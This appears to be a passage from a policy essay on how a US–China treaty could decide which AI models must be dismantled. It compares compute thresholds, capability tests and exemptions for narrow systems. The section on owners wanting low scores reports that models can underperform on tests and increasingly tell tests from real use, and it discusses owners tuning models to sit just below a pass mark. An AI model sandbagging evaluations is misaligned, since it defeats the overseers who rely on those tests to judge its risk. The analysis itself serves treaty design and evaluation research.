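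When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as a model's first large training run. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 percent. They recommended counting only the first run, partly because fine-tuning added so little to the total.

Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, particularly for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues put R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. Both figures are rounded, but the gap is far more than 1 percent. It is unclear how typical this is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from a research group that tracks AI trends, finds too little public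 data on post-training compute to identify a trend.

Reasoning models also get better results when they run for longer, which adds nothing to their training compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the same weights, scored about 50 on one widely used index of ability when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it didn't. A threshold based on training compute would not account for how long a model's owner lets it run.

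Barnett suggests that a dangerous amount of reasoning might require the computing power of large clusters, which inspectors might already be monitoring. Monitoring would help more against an owner who wanted to run thousands of copies at once than against someone who needed one good answer and could wait a month for it.

### How quickly the compute needed is falling

Barnett cites estimates that better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has a dangerous skill on the day the agreement is signed. The table shows how much compute a newcomer would need to match it if the reduction continued at a steady rate.

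| Reduction per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² |
| 60 times | 2 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

MIRI's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent developers from training a system with that skill for about two years at the slowest rate. At the fastest rate, a training run below even MIRI's monitoring threshold could produce it within that time.

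The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only their first large training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, including a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× Per Year*, used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the benefits of post-training. Scher also studied a different question, which was how soon others can reach a level of ability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Unlike the pioneer, followers know that the goal is achievable, and they may be able to train on the pioneer's outputs.

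Scher used these models' scores on an index of ten tests. For each of several score levels, Scher drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Depending on the line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 30,000 a year, and several lines rested on only two or three models. The average of the trends, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, is a factor of about 60 a year, and the median is 16. Scher forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

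A critic commenting on the post argued that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. Newer models may also do well because their developers trained them for the tests. But the same critic thought 3 was too low for this kind of catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold reduction over the next year at one level of ability.

Epoch AI found published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year. Its best guess is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The rate is hard to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy before they can be used to measure a long trend. Many estimates also wrongly assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

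Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the gains in the first stage of training came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the design behind today's language models needed about 6 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The study extrapolated from small experiments to runs of 10²³ FLOP, so its figures for large runs are shaky. If the pattern holds, a small secret run would benefit less from these innovations than a large one, although better data could still help the small run a great deal.

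A treaty should probably plan for the catch-up rate, because the danger is that somebody reproduces an existing ability with much less compute. The rate matters for existing models too. If the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP model finished in 2026 may match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2025, so a single threshold will be too strict for old models or too lax for new ones.

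Negotiators could set a different threshold for each year, such as 10²⁶ FLOP for models that finished training in 2024, 10²⁵ for 2025 and 10²⁴ for 2026. Owners would then have a reason to claim that their models were older than they are, so inspectors would need to establish when a model was trained as well as how much compute it used.

### Deciding what to count

Suppose a laboratory uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model's first large training run, 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, 10²⁴ on generating training text with another model, and 3 × 10²⁴ on trial versions that it throws away. Whether the finished model is above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on which of these uses the rule counts.

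Heim and Koessler would count 6 × 10²⁴, so the model is below the line. An explanatory passage in the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of training data, which raises the total to 9 × 10²⁴, still below the line. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer used to make the model, including failed attempts. Their total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the model is covered.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends leaving discarded versions and repeated computations out of the training compute total. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then shift much of a project's compute into the excluded categories. They also want to count upstream work, such as training a teacher model whose outputs the new model learned from. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of R1, V3's teacher.

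Casper and colleagues would let a developer exclude the compute behind an open model that someone else released for free, and compute used purely to make a model safer. Neither exemption suits dismantlement. If an army unit downloaded an open model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and added 10²⁴ FLOP of its own training, it would report only the 10²⁴. Casper and colleagues recognise that regulators may want a special rule for models built on one that is already above the threshold. The safety exemption is meant to avoid discouraging safety work, but it can't serve that purpose once the training is over.

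Counting all the compute used to develop a model closes the most loopholes, but it may be the wrong approach for a treaty between rivals. Failed versions leave little or no trace in the finished weights, so a rival would have to trust the owner's account of them. It may be better to count only the first training run and all post-training of the surviving model, and to lower the threshold to make up for the compute left out. Teacher models are a harder case, because leaving out their compute can hide most of the compute used to produce a small model.

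A rule must also define what counts as an operation. Chips calculate faster but less precisely when they use numbers with fewer bits. Scher and colleagues count either the operations the chips actually performed or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so using 8-bit numbers doesn't lower the count. The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, which handle numbers with a fractional part, so it might not cover a model trained with whole-number arithmetic. The revoked American order covered both kinds of operation. Heim and Koessler advise lawmakers to write just "operations".

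### Reconstructing a finished training run

Even an agreed counting rule is hard to apply to training that ended months or years ago, because nobody can read the number of operations directly from a file of weights. Existing laws in the EU and the United States rely instead on what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds no independent technical way to verify those figures in either place. A rival checking the total would have to piece it together from several kinds of evidence.

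**Model size.** Inspectors with access to the weights can count the parameters and see how many the model uses for each token. That gives them one of the two numbers in the formula. The other, the number of training tokens, varies widely between models of the same size. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 70B is the same size and took more than ten times as much compute.

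A stored dataset shows how much text the developer had, but not how many times the model was trained on it. An owner who wants a lower compute total could hand over only part of the data. Inspectors might catch this if the model reproduces passages missing from that part, but a model that reproduces none may still have been trained on the withheld text.

A good training log records the number of tokens and the model's error at each step. Inspectors would want to test the log in case the developer had altered it. If the developer kept checkpoints, inspectors could repeat the training between two neighbouring ones and see whether they got the same result. Several of the verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include rerunning declared work in this way. A match would support the record of that stretch of training, but it wouldn't rule out further training that the developer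 had left out of the log. For older models, the developer may have deleted the checkpoints years ago for ordinary reasons.

Cloud companies keep billing records of how many chips each customer used, of what type and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use, but the records miss computers a developer owns, and one company's records don't show what a customer used at another. Electricity meters give a rougher estimate of computing use. Training BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which is a steady 150 kilowatts, but meter readings don't show whether the power went into training a model or other computing, such as weather forecasting.

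Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against an owner who wants to cheat. Secure meters built into chips could provide stronger evidence, but they would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. They also could not show how much compute was used to train a model before they were installed.

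Hardware records are most useful for setting an upper limit on the computing a data centre could have done. If it had 10,000 H100s for 90 days and each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it performed at most about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough to train three models at 10²⁵ FLOP each or thirty at 10²⁴, and the records alone don't show which. A rival could add up a country's declared training runs and compare them with the total capacity of its chips. But most laboratories also use a great deal of computing for experiments and customers, so even an honest declaration would fall well short of total capacity, and a country could hide a secret training run in the difference.

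These kinds of evidence are stronger together, because a forged log would have to match the electricity bill and the cloud company's invoices. That would be hard for a private company to arrange, but easier for a government that controls the laboratory, the power supplier and the data centre.

To deal with the uncertainty, the treaty could presume that every model was trained on 15 trillion tokens unless its owner proved otherwise. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then cover any model that uses more than about 110 billion parameters per token, a number inspectors could check from the weights. This rule would cover some weaker models whose owners had lost their records, and it would miss a smaller model trained on far more than 15 trillion tokens unless a rival could prove the larger figure.

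### Numerical limits in earlier treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of them. It capped new battleships at 35,000 tons. The negotiators had to agree on a counting rule here too, and they chose to measure a ship fully equipped and ready for sea but without its fuel or reserve boiler water. An inspector who doubted the declared figure could, at least in principle, measure the ship again, which is impossible for a training run that has finished.

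As Scher and colleagues note, the treaty listed by name the existing ships that had to go, rather than using the tonnage limit to select them. A list worked well for battleships because everyone knew which ones existed. Similarly, the parties to an AI agreement might name the flagship models they know about and use a compute threshold for new training and undeclared models.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 dealt with a problem closer to that of reconstructing past compute. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A test was over before the other side could measure it, so each side estimated the size of the explosion from the tremors it caused. The same explosion causes stronger tremors in some kinds of rock than in others. The two countries therefore agreed to exchange information about the geology of their test sites and the true size of some past explosions,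 to help each side calibrate its instruments. They also accepted that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the calibration. Each side might choose a few old, harmless models and hand over everything about them, including logs, data and electricity records. The other side could then check how accurate its estimates were before using the same methods on models that mattered. The margin for small errors would also be useful, since two honest experts could easily disagree by a few percent about the training compute of a model near the threshold.

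The nuclear case also shows how long such arguments can last. The United States and the Soviet Union disputed the accuracy of the estimates for years, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, after they agreed to measurements at the test sites. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run produces no tremor that a station in another country can record.

### Revising the threshold

Any threshold the parties choose will need to change. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators review thresholds every three to six months. Falling compute requirements are a reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that there may also be reason to raise it, if researchers learn that models above it are harmless or if so many models cross it that inspectors can't keep up.

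Under the MIRI draft, a technical body monitors AI progress and proposes changes to the thresholds. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of that body can change a threshold immediately for 30 days. To last longer, the change needs the approval of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, either of which can veto it.

Thirty days is a sensible trial period for a limit on training, because a developer can pause a run and resume it later. It is less suitable for dismantlement, because if an owner erased a model the day after an emergency change brought it under the agreement, a veto a month later would come too late. During the 30 days, the owner should have to shut the model down and seal the weights under joint guard. The owner should have to erase them only if the council confirms the change.

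The veto also makes the threshold hard to lower, because a lower one will often cover more of one country's models than the other's, and the country with more to lose can block it. If both countries use their vetoes this way, the threshold will stay where it was at signing. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year, a newcomer could match a model right at the threshold two years later with a hundredth of the compute.

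The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on a schedule for lowering the threshold when they sign. For example, the threshold could fall by a factor of three every year unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged. A country that wanted to stop a reduction would then have to persuade its rival.

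## Defining covered systems by what they can do

A compute threshold measures only how much computing went into a model, however often the parties lower it, but a rival government worries about what the model can do. A capability threshold covers any model above a stated level of ability. It could cover a small model that can break into well-defended networks and exempt a large one with no dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues decided against a capability threshold because, they said, nobody can predict a model's abilities before training. That objection doesn't apply to models that testers can already run.

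The parties would still have to agree on which abilities matter and what level of each is too high. They would also need test results that both governments believe, although each model's owner has a strong reason to make it look harmless.

### Turning a definition into a test

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has the most extreme definition. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test whether a system meets this definition. The draft doesn't depend on such a test, because the same article treats any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, the compute thresholds determine what is covered. A dismantlement agreement that used this definition alone would probably cover nothing, because every owner would deny that its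 model could destroy humanity and no inspector could prove otherwise.

Barnett sets a lower bar with the category of "catastrophically dangerous" models, which can cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to develop a system that could, or do either after modification. This breadth suits Barnett's aim of preventing anyone from training such models. For models already in service, the word "substantially" is a problem because a programming assistant that saves AI researchers an hour a day helps to develop every later system. Barnett accepts that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could drive dangerous AI development by itself. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, also correspond too loosely to levels of risk to support clear red lines.

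The agreement could make the part about modification testable by letting inspectors fine-tune a model with up to a stated amount of compute. The agreement would cover any model that then reached the pass mark. The limit should at least match the compute an owner could use unobserved. The MIRI draft leaves 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and at its assumed speed they could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year of training. Inspectors would have to use that much compute on each model or accept that its owner could train it further than they did.

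Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, attributes the danger to a combination of high autonomy (acting with little supervision), high generality (working across many fields and adapting to new ones) and high intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Drafters could write a separate test for each, such as how many hours a model can work without help, how many fields it matches a professional in, and how it compares with the best experts. But a definition that requires all three would be easy to evade. Aguirre notes that added software can turn a language model into an agent, so an owner could remove that software before inspectors arrive and put it back afterwards. The definition would also fail to cover a narrow system with one dangerous ability.

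A definition can set a precise threshold and still miss systems it should cover. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined artificial general intelligence as a system that would earn OpenAI $100 billion. An accountant could check that figure, but a military model with no customers would never reach it, however capable it was.

AI companies have written more practical definitions, because their own safety rules depend on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

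The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "high" capability level for three fields. In biology and chemistry, a model reached that level if it gave a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. In cybersecurity, it had to automate either a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and use of serious software flaws. In AI research, it had to be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's May 2025 policy instead measured AI research capability by whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

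These thresholds are closer to tests because they name a task and a point of comparison. The cybersecurity threshold is the easiest to use because testers can build a copy of a defended network, let the model attack it and count the successes. The biology threshold needs an experiment in which one group of novices uses the model, another uses only the internet, and both attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. That takes months, and the two governments would first have to agree that the stand-ins were realistic. The research thresholds refer to a company's own staff, whom a rival can't observe working with and without the model, so a treaty would have to replace these thresholds with a fixed set of research problems.

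The burden of proof matters as much as the capability level. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Companies can act without proof here because an unnecessary safeguard does them fairly little harm. A treaty that made owners erase every model for which testers couldn't rule out a danger would probably cover most leading models released since then. But if the treaty required proof of danger, it would exempt any model whose testers ran out of time to establish it.

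A pass mark must also state how reliably a model has to succeed. METR, a research group that tests AI models, rates them by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks they can finish. In early 2025 METR found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of the tasks that take a person just under an hour, and 80 percent of those that take about 15 minutes. A rule covering models that can do half-hour tasks would therefore have covered Claude if it required 50 percent reliability, but not if it required 80 percent. For hacking, 50 percent is probably the right threshold, because an attacker who can keep trying has to get in only once.

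### Why a low score proves little

Testers begin a capability evaluation with a harm, such as an attack on a power company, and break it down into tasks they can set safely. In a capture-the-flag exercise, they hide a string of text on a deliberately vulnerable computer. They give the model instructions, a command line and a token limit, and a program checks whether the model submits the right string. Longer exercises imitate a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has one called The Last Ones, a simulated network with 32 milestones leading to a final objective. Testers usually run each task several times because a model may solve it once and fail the next time.

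Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, at least under the test's conditions, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, because better instructions, tools or further training might let the model succeed where it failed before. The paper cites GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, which in one set of tests could exploit only 5 percent of the software flaws of a common type. Another team, Project Naptime, built better scaffolding for the same model, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

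Newer models have the same problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK institute, tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models far more tokens than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in half of those attempts they told it whether its answers were right. The table shows how much the larger allowance added to the average score.

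| Test | Usual allowance (tokens) | Larger allowance (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
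| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Submitting more than one answer raised scores on all five tests by 6 to 17 points. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the answers was right, which overstates what a model can do for a user who can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones. This is a fair way to count break-ins, because an intruder can tell when an attempt has worked.

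McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag hacking tasks, and these results bear most directly on a treaty. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the results don't show their full ability. Newer models generally got further with large token allowances. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A test with a small fixed allowance can therefore underrate the newest models most, and these are the main concern of a dismantlement agreement.

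When a model's score stops rising, inspectors still haven't found the model's limit. Two models' scores levelled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to lack the skill to go further, while the much newer Claude Mythos Preview had already reached most of the milestones. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve.

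Inspectors can at least tell whether a model stopped on its own or ran out of tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while another did so on 19 percent. A treaty could class failures at the limit as unfinished tests, so that an owner couldn't argue for a low token limit and then cite the low score that resulted.

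However, a larger budget doesn't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench scores rose with the money and tokens spent on each task. But in a test of defensive work, where models investigate attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some competitors. Inspectors would need good tools as well as a large budget.

Those tools can come from another model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolding that raised two weaker models' scores on tests of reasoning about what other people believe, without changing the weaker models' weights. The weaker of the two gained more. It is unclear whether the effect extends to hacking or biology. If it does, an owner could have its flagship model write scaffolding for a permitted model, erase the flagship in front of inspectors and keep the scaffolding. The permitted model might then exceed a capability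 threshold that it was well below when the agreement was signed.

Testers also find only the abilities they look for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that models sometimes have abilities that no researcher has noticed. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a language model trained partly on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss. They add that a model that fails at some parts of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material in its instructions. Passing every test on a treaty's list would not rule out either possibility.

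Testing a single model could use nearly 18 billion tokens, with five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Inspectors couldn't do that for every model in a country, so they would still want to use compute as a first filter.

### When the owner wants a low score

Companies normally want high scores on capability tests because customers and investors look at them. Under a dismantlement agreement, an owner who hopes to keep a model wants it to score just below the threshold for coverage. The owner also knows the model better than any inspector and may have months to prepare it for the tests.

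A low test score can mislead inspectors even when the model's owner is honest. According to Bengio and colleagues, experiments have shown that models can score below their real ability on tests, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Barnett and Thiergart discuss a proposal to bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model. They think this might work for skills that people can already demonstrate, such as exploiting known kinds of software flaw. It would fail for attacks that no human has thought of, since nobody could supply the training examples.

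Inspectors who know that tests can miss dangerous abilities may refuse to accept any result, like the American diplomats in *AI 2027*. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty and do not prove that a model has a dangerous hidden ability. If an inspector could treat every failure on a test as concealment, the agreement would cover every model, and testing would serve no purpose.

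A past success helps inspectors because it proves that a model has an ability, and the owner can't disprove that with a later failure. Many companies published their models' scores when they still had every reason to show the models at their best. A treaty could cover any model with a credible past result above the pass mark, whoever obtained it. Companies might respond by publishing less as negotiations approached, and a military model may have no public record at all. But the rule would at least stop an owner from advertising a model as highly skilled at hacking and later declaring it harmless.

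Drafters may also have to resist a more sympathetic argument for exempting a model, that it can do harm but shows no tendency to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates ability from propensity, meaning how readily a model uses an ability. Both matter to a company deciding whether to release a product, but a rival state has less reason to care about propensity. The model's owner gives it instructions and can train it to use its abilities more readily, so the rival mainly has to fear what the model can do when its owner wants it to.

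### What testers would need from the owner

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse works only if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. A company testing its own product can in principle meet this condition, because it can give testers a version without safety training or let them fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, while ordinary users can do neither. The company loses this advantage if someone steals the weights.

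In a dismantlement agreement, the attacker to worry about is the model's owner, who already has the weights, the training code and the people who built the model. A visiting team from a rival state would have to get more out of the model in a few weeks than its makers could in several years. The team might outdo a small military laboratory, but it is unlikely to outdo a leading company.

How much a test can show therefore depends on how much access inspectors have. If they can only send the model questions, they can vary the instructions and attach their own tools. If they could also fine-tune it, they would come closer to what the owner could do. With a copy of the weights, they could do everything the owner can, but they could also keep the model, which would be worse for the owner than erasing it.

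Existing arrangements between companies and governments depend on more trust than rival states have in each other. Anthropic gave the UK institute an earlier and a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the later one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Testers who had seen only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the model, even though the test itself was sound. A state that could choose which checkpoint to hand over would have reason to choose the less capable one.

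Testing the products a company sells wouldn't be enough either. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and that outsiders often don't learn how models performed in internal evaluations. A rival would need access to models it might not know exist.

The testers also have reasons to keep their tasks secret. An owner who saw the tasks in advance could prepare the model for them. The tasks themselves may be dangerous too, because testing for some abilities can mean asking a model to do part of the work of developing a weapon. A realistic hacking test might rely on a software flaw that the testers' intelligence service has found and kept secret, and using it in the test would reveal it to the rival.

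Both sides therefore want to control the computer that runs the test. The owner can read the tasks if the computer is its own, and the testers hold the weights if it is theirs. A machine that both sides trust would solve this, but neither government would accept one easily. Even then, the testers should assume that the owner has learned the tasks after one use. They would need new tasks for every inspection and would have to show that the new set was as hard as the old.

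### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose the parties agree on 100 network-intrusion tasks and consider a model dangerous if its owner, making every effort, could get it to solve at least 60. Inspectors can see only the score from their own test, which will usually be lower than the best score the owner could get. The table gives both scores for eight invented models.

| Model | Inspectors' score | Score with the owner's full effort | Dangerous? |
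|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 90 | Yes |
| B | 52 | 66 | Yes |
| C | 49 | 57 | No |
| D | 46 | 50 | No |
| E | 33 | 64 | Yes |
| F | 31 | 40 | No |
| G | 30 | 34 | No |
| H | 12 | 15 | No |

If the treaty set the pass mark at 60, it would cover only model A, although B and E are dangerous too. The parties could allow for the test's weakness by subtracting a safety margin from the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Margin | Models covered | Wrongly covered | Wrongly spared |
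|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | A | None | B, E |
| 45 | 15 | A, B, C, D | C, D | E |
| 30 | 30 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | C, D, F, G | None |

A margin of 15 points catches B but also covers two harmless models. A margin of 30 also catches E but adds two more harmless models, so the agreement covers seven of the eight and exempts only the weakest. A pass mark of 33 would have caught E without F or G, but inspectors couldn't know that because they can't see what each owner could achieve.

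A margin of 15 is a little more than the average gain that McFadyen and colleagues found on two of their tests from a larger token allowance, and close to what repeated answers added on several. But the two effects can add up, and better tools can do much more. They took GPT-4 Turbo from 5 percent to 100 percent on the same kind of flaw, and a margin large enough to allow for that would cover almost every system. Money is therefore probably best spent on improving the test before widening the margin. If inspectors had spent longer on model E and got it to 50, a pass mark of 45 would have caught all three dangerous models.

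A model can also score low by chance. One that solves half of such tasks on average would still score below 45 in about 14 percent of single runs of 100 tasks, and its owner would then keep it. If testers ran every task five times and took the average, that would happen only about 1 percent of the time, assuming that the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard. Owners might ask for a second test after a score of 45 or more. The highest score should count, because otherwise an owner could keep asking for tests until the model scored below 45 by chance.

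The parties could also require the owner of any model that scored just below the pass mark to seal it for six months while inspectors tested it further. With a pass mark of 45, this might apply to scores from 30 to 44, which would include E, F and G. Inspectors would get a second chance to assess E without permanently taking F and G from their owners. The rule would also give owners less reason to bring a model to 44 and stop there, which they will otherwise try to do as soon as they know the mark.

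Under company frameworks, developers similarly often look for easier "precursor" skills, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, so that they are warned in time. Barnett and Thiergart object that a precursor may appear at the same time as the dangerous skill, or not come first at all. This objection is weaker for a model that has finished training, because inspectors want to know what it can do now. It still applies to anything the owner might add later, because better scaffolding can improve both skills at once.

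### Absolute and relative thresholds

A pass mark of 45 out of 100 is an absolute threshold because it depends only on what the model itself can do. Owners know what standard applies to them when they sign, and one country's progress doesn't change another's duties. An absolute threshold also corresponds closely to the harm, since a model that can shut down a power grid is dangerous however many others can do the same.

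How dangerous an ability is, however, depends on the world around the model. As defenders repair old flaws, an attack that worked in 2026 may become harmless, and a treaty that still tested for it would cover models for no good reason. The danger can also grow. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* points out that a model might later gain abilities by using newer models as tools, and that society might prove less resilient than expected. The parties would have to update the test tasks, and each update would reopen the argument about where to set the threshold.

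A relative threshold would cover any model that is clearly better than the best system the agreement lets everyone keep. This fits the reason for the agreement, because governments most fear a rival having an advantage. If anyone can download a model that solves 50 of the 100 intrusion tasks, forcing a government to erase a private model that solves 48 does not make its rival safer.

Relative results are also somewhat easier to trust, because testers can give both models the same tools and tokens, so poor tools lower both scores. The errors won't cancel completely, since newer models often gain more from a large token allowance. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over a wide range of allowances, giving each generation the same amount. A treaty should go by the comparison with the largest allowance.

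A relative threshold doesn't limit how dangerous permitted systems can be. If the best permitted system can already help a novice make a pathogen, every other model is allowed to have that ability too. The threshold can also rise over time. Suppose it covers any model that beats the best permitted one by more than 5 points. A new model that is 4 points better is allowed and becomes the new standard, so after ten such steps the permitted level has risen by 40 points. The joint successor that the two countries might receive in exchange would cause a worse problem. If it counted as a permitted system and was better than every national one, no national system would exceed the threshold, and neither country would have to dismantle anything.

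Drafters could avoid the creep by naming one old model as the permanent reference. Whenever testers wrote a new set of secret tasks, they would run the reference model on it first. If the model had solved 30 tasks in the old set but only 20 in the new one, they would know the new set was harder and could lower the pass mark to match. This would keep the threshold at roughly the same level of ability as the tasks changed. Both governments would need to be confident that the reference model was harmless, and testers would have to recheck it as tools improved, because better scaffolding could make it dangerous.

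The two kinds of threshold also differ in what each country would lose. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the best permitted system were roughly as good as China's leading models, a relative threshold would require the United States to give up its most advanced systems and China to give up very little. An absolute threshold low enough to cover both countries' leading models would require each to give up something, which should make it easier for the United States to accept.

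## Exempting narrow systems

Whatever threshold the two governments choose, each will want to keep systems that read X-rays, route freight or guide missiles. Proposals for restraining AI therefore usually exempt narrow systems, which do one kind of task and little else. Scher and colleagues think their proposed ban on superintelligence may have to last for decades, and few governments would stop improving medical software for that long. Barnett would likewise let developers keep training models for "narrow, safe domains".

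Exemptions also help attract signatories. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises its members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. A state that gave up its general models could similarly keep its medical and industrial ones. But an owner who wants to keep a covered system can describe it as narrow, so the effect of an exemption depends heavily on who decides which systems are narrow and by what test.

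### MIRI's carve-outs

Under the MIRI draft, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP normally needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The developer must also show the treaty's technical body all its code and data. That body can grant carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. A carve-out can create a presumption that runs in this range will be approved, or allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would otherwise be banned. The United States or China can veto any carve-out.

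A separate article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The draft never defines a narrow system. Its definition of AI covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues concede that this definition may be too broad and that it shouldn't apply to spellcheckers.

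Letting an official decide works for new training, because a developer who is refused loses only a planned project. Under a dismantlement agreement, however, a hospital could lose software it already uses. China could veto an exemption for American cancer-screening models to win a concession on another issue, and the United States could do the same to Chinese models. The parties would therefore do better to write the exemption into the agreement, which requires a definition of narrow systems.

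### Four meanings of "narrow"

People call an AI system narrow for at least four different reasons:

- **Narrow data:** its developer trained it only on material from one field, such as protein sequences.
- **Narrow interface:** the software around it accepts only certain inputs or returns only certain outputs.
- **Narrow purpose:** its owner uses it for one job.
- **Narrow ability:** it can do only one kind of task, whatever anyone asks of it.

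Suppose a company fine-tunes a general language model on medical textbooks and sells it to hospitals as a medical assistant, in an app that declines questions on other subjects. The assistant has a narrow purpose and, if the app blocks everything else, a narrow interface. But the model was first trained on a large part of the internet, so it can probably still write code or plan a break-in.

A medical app limits what a hospital's doctors can do with a model, but the company with the weights can still run the model without the app. An exemption based on purpose or interface would therefore let a government keep its flagship model by putting it in a medical app.

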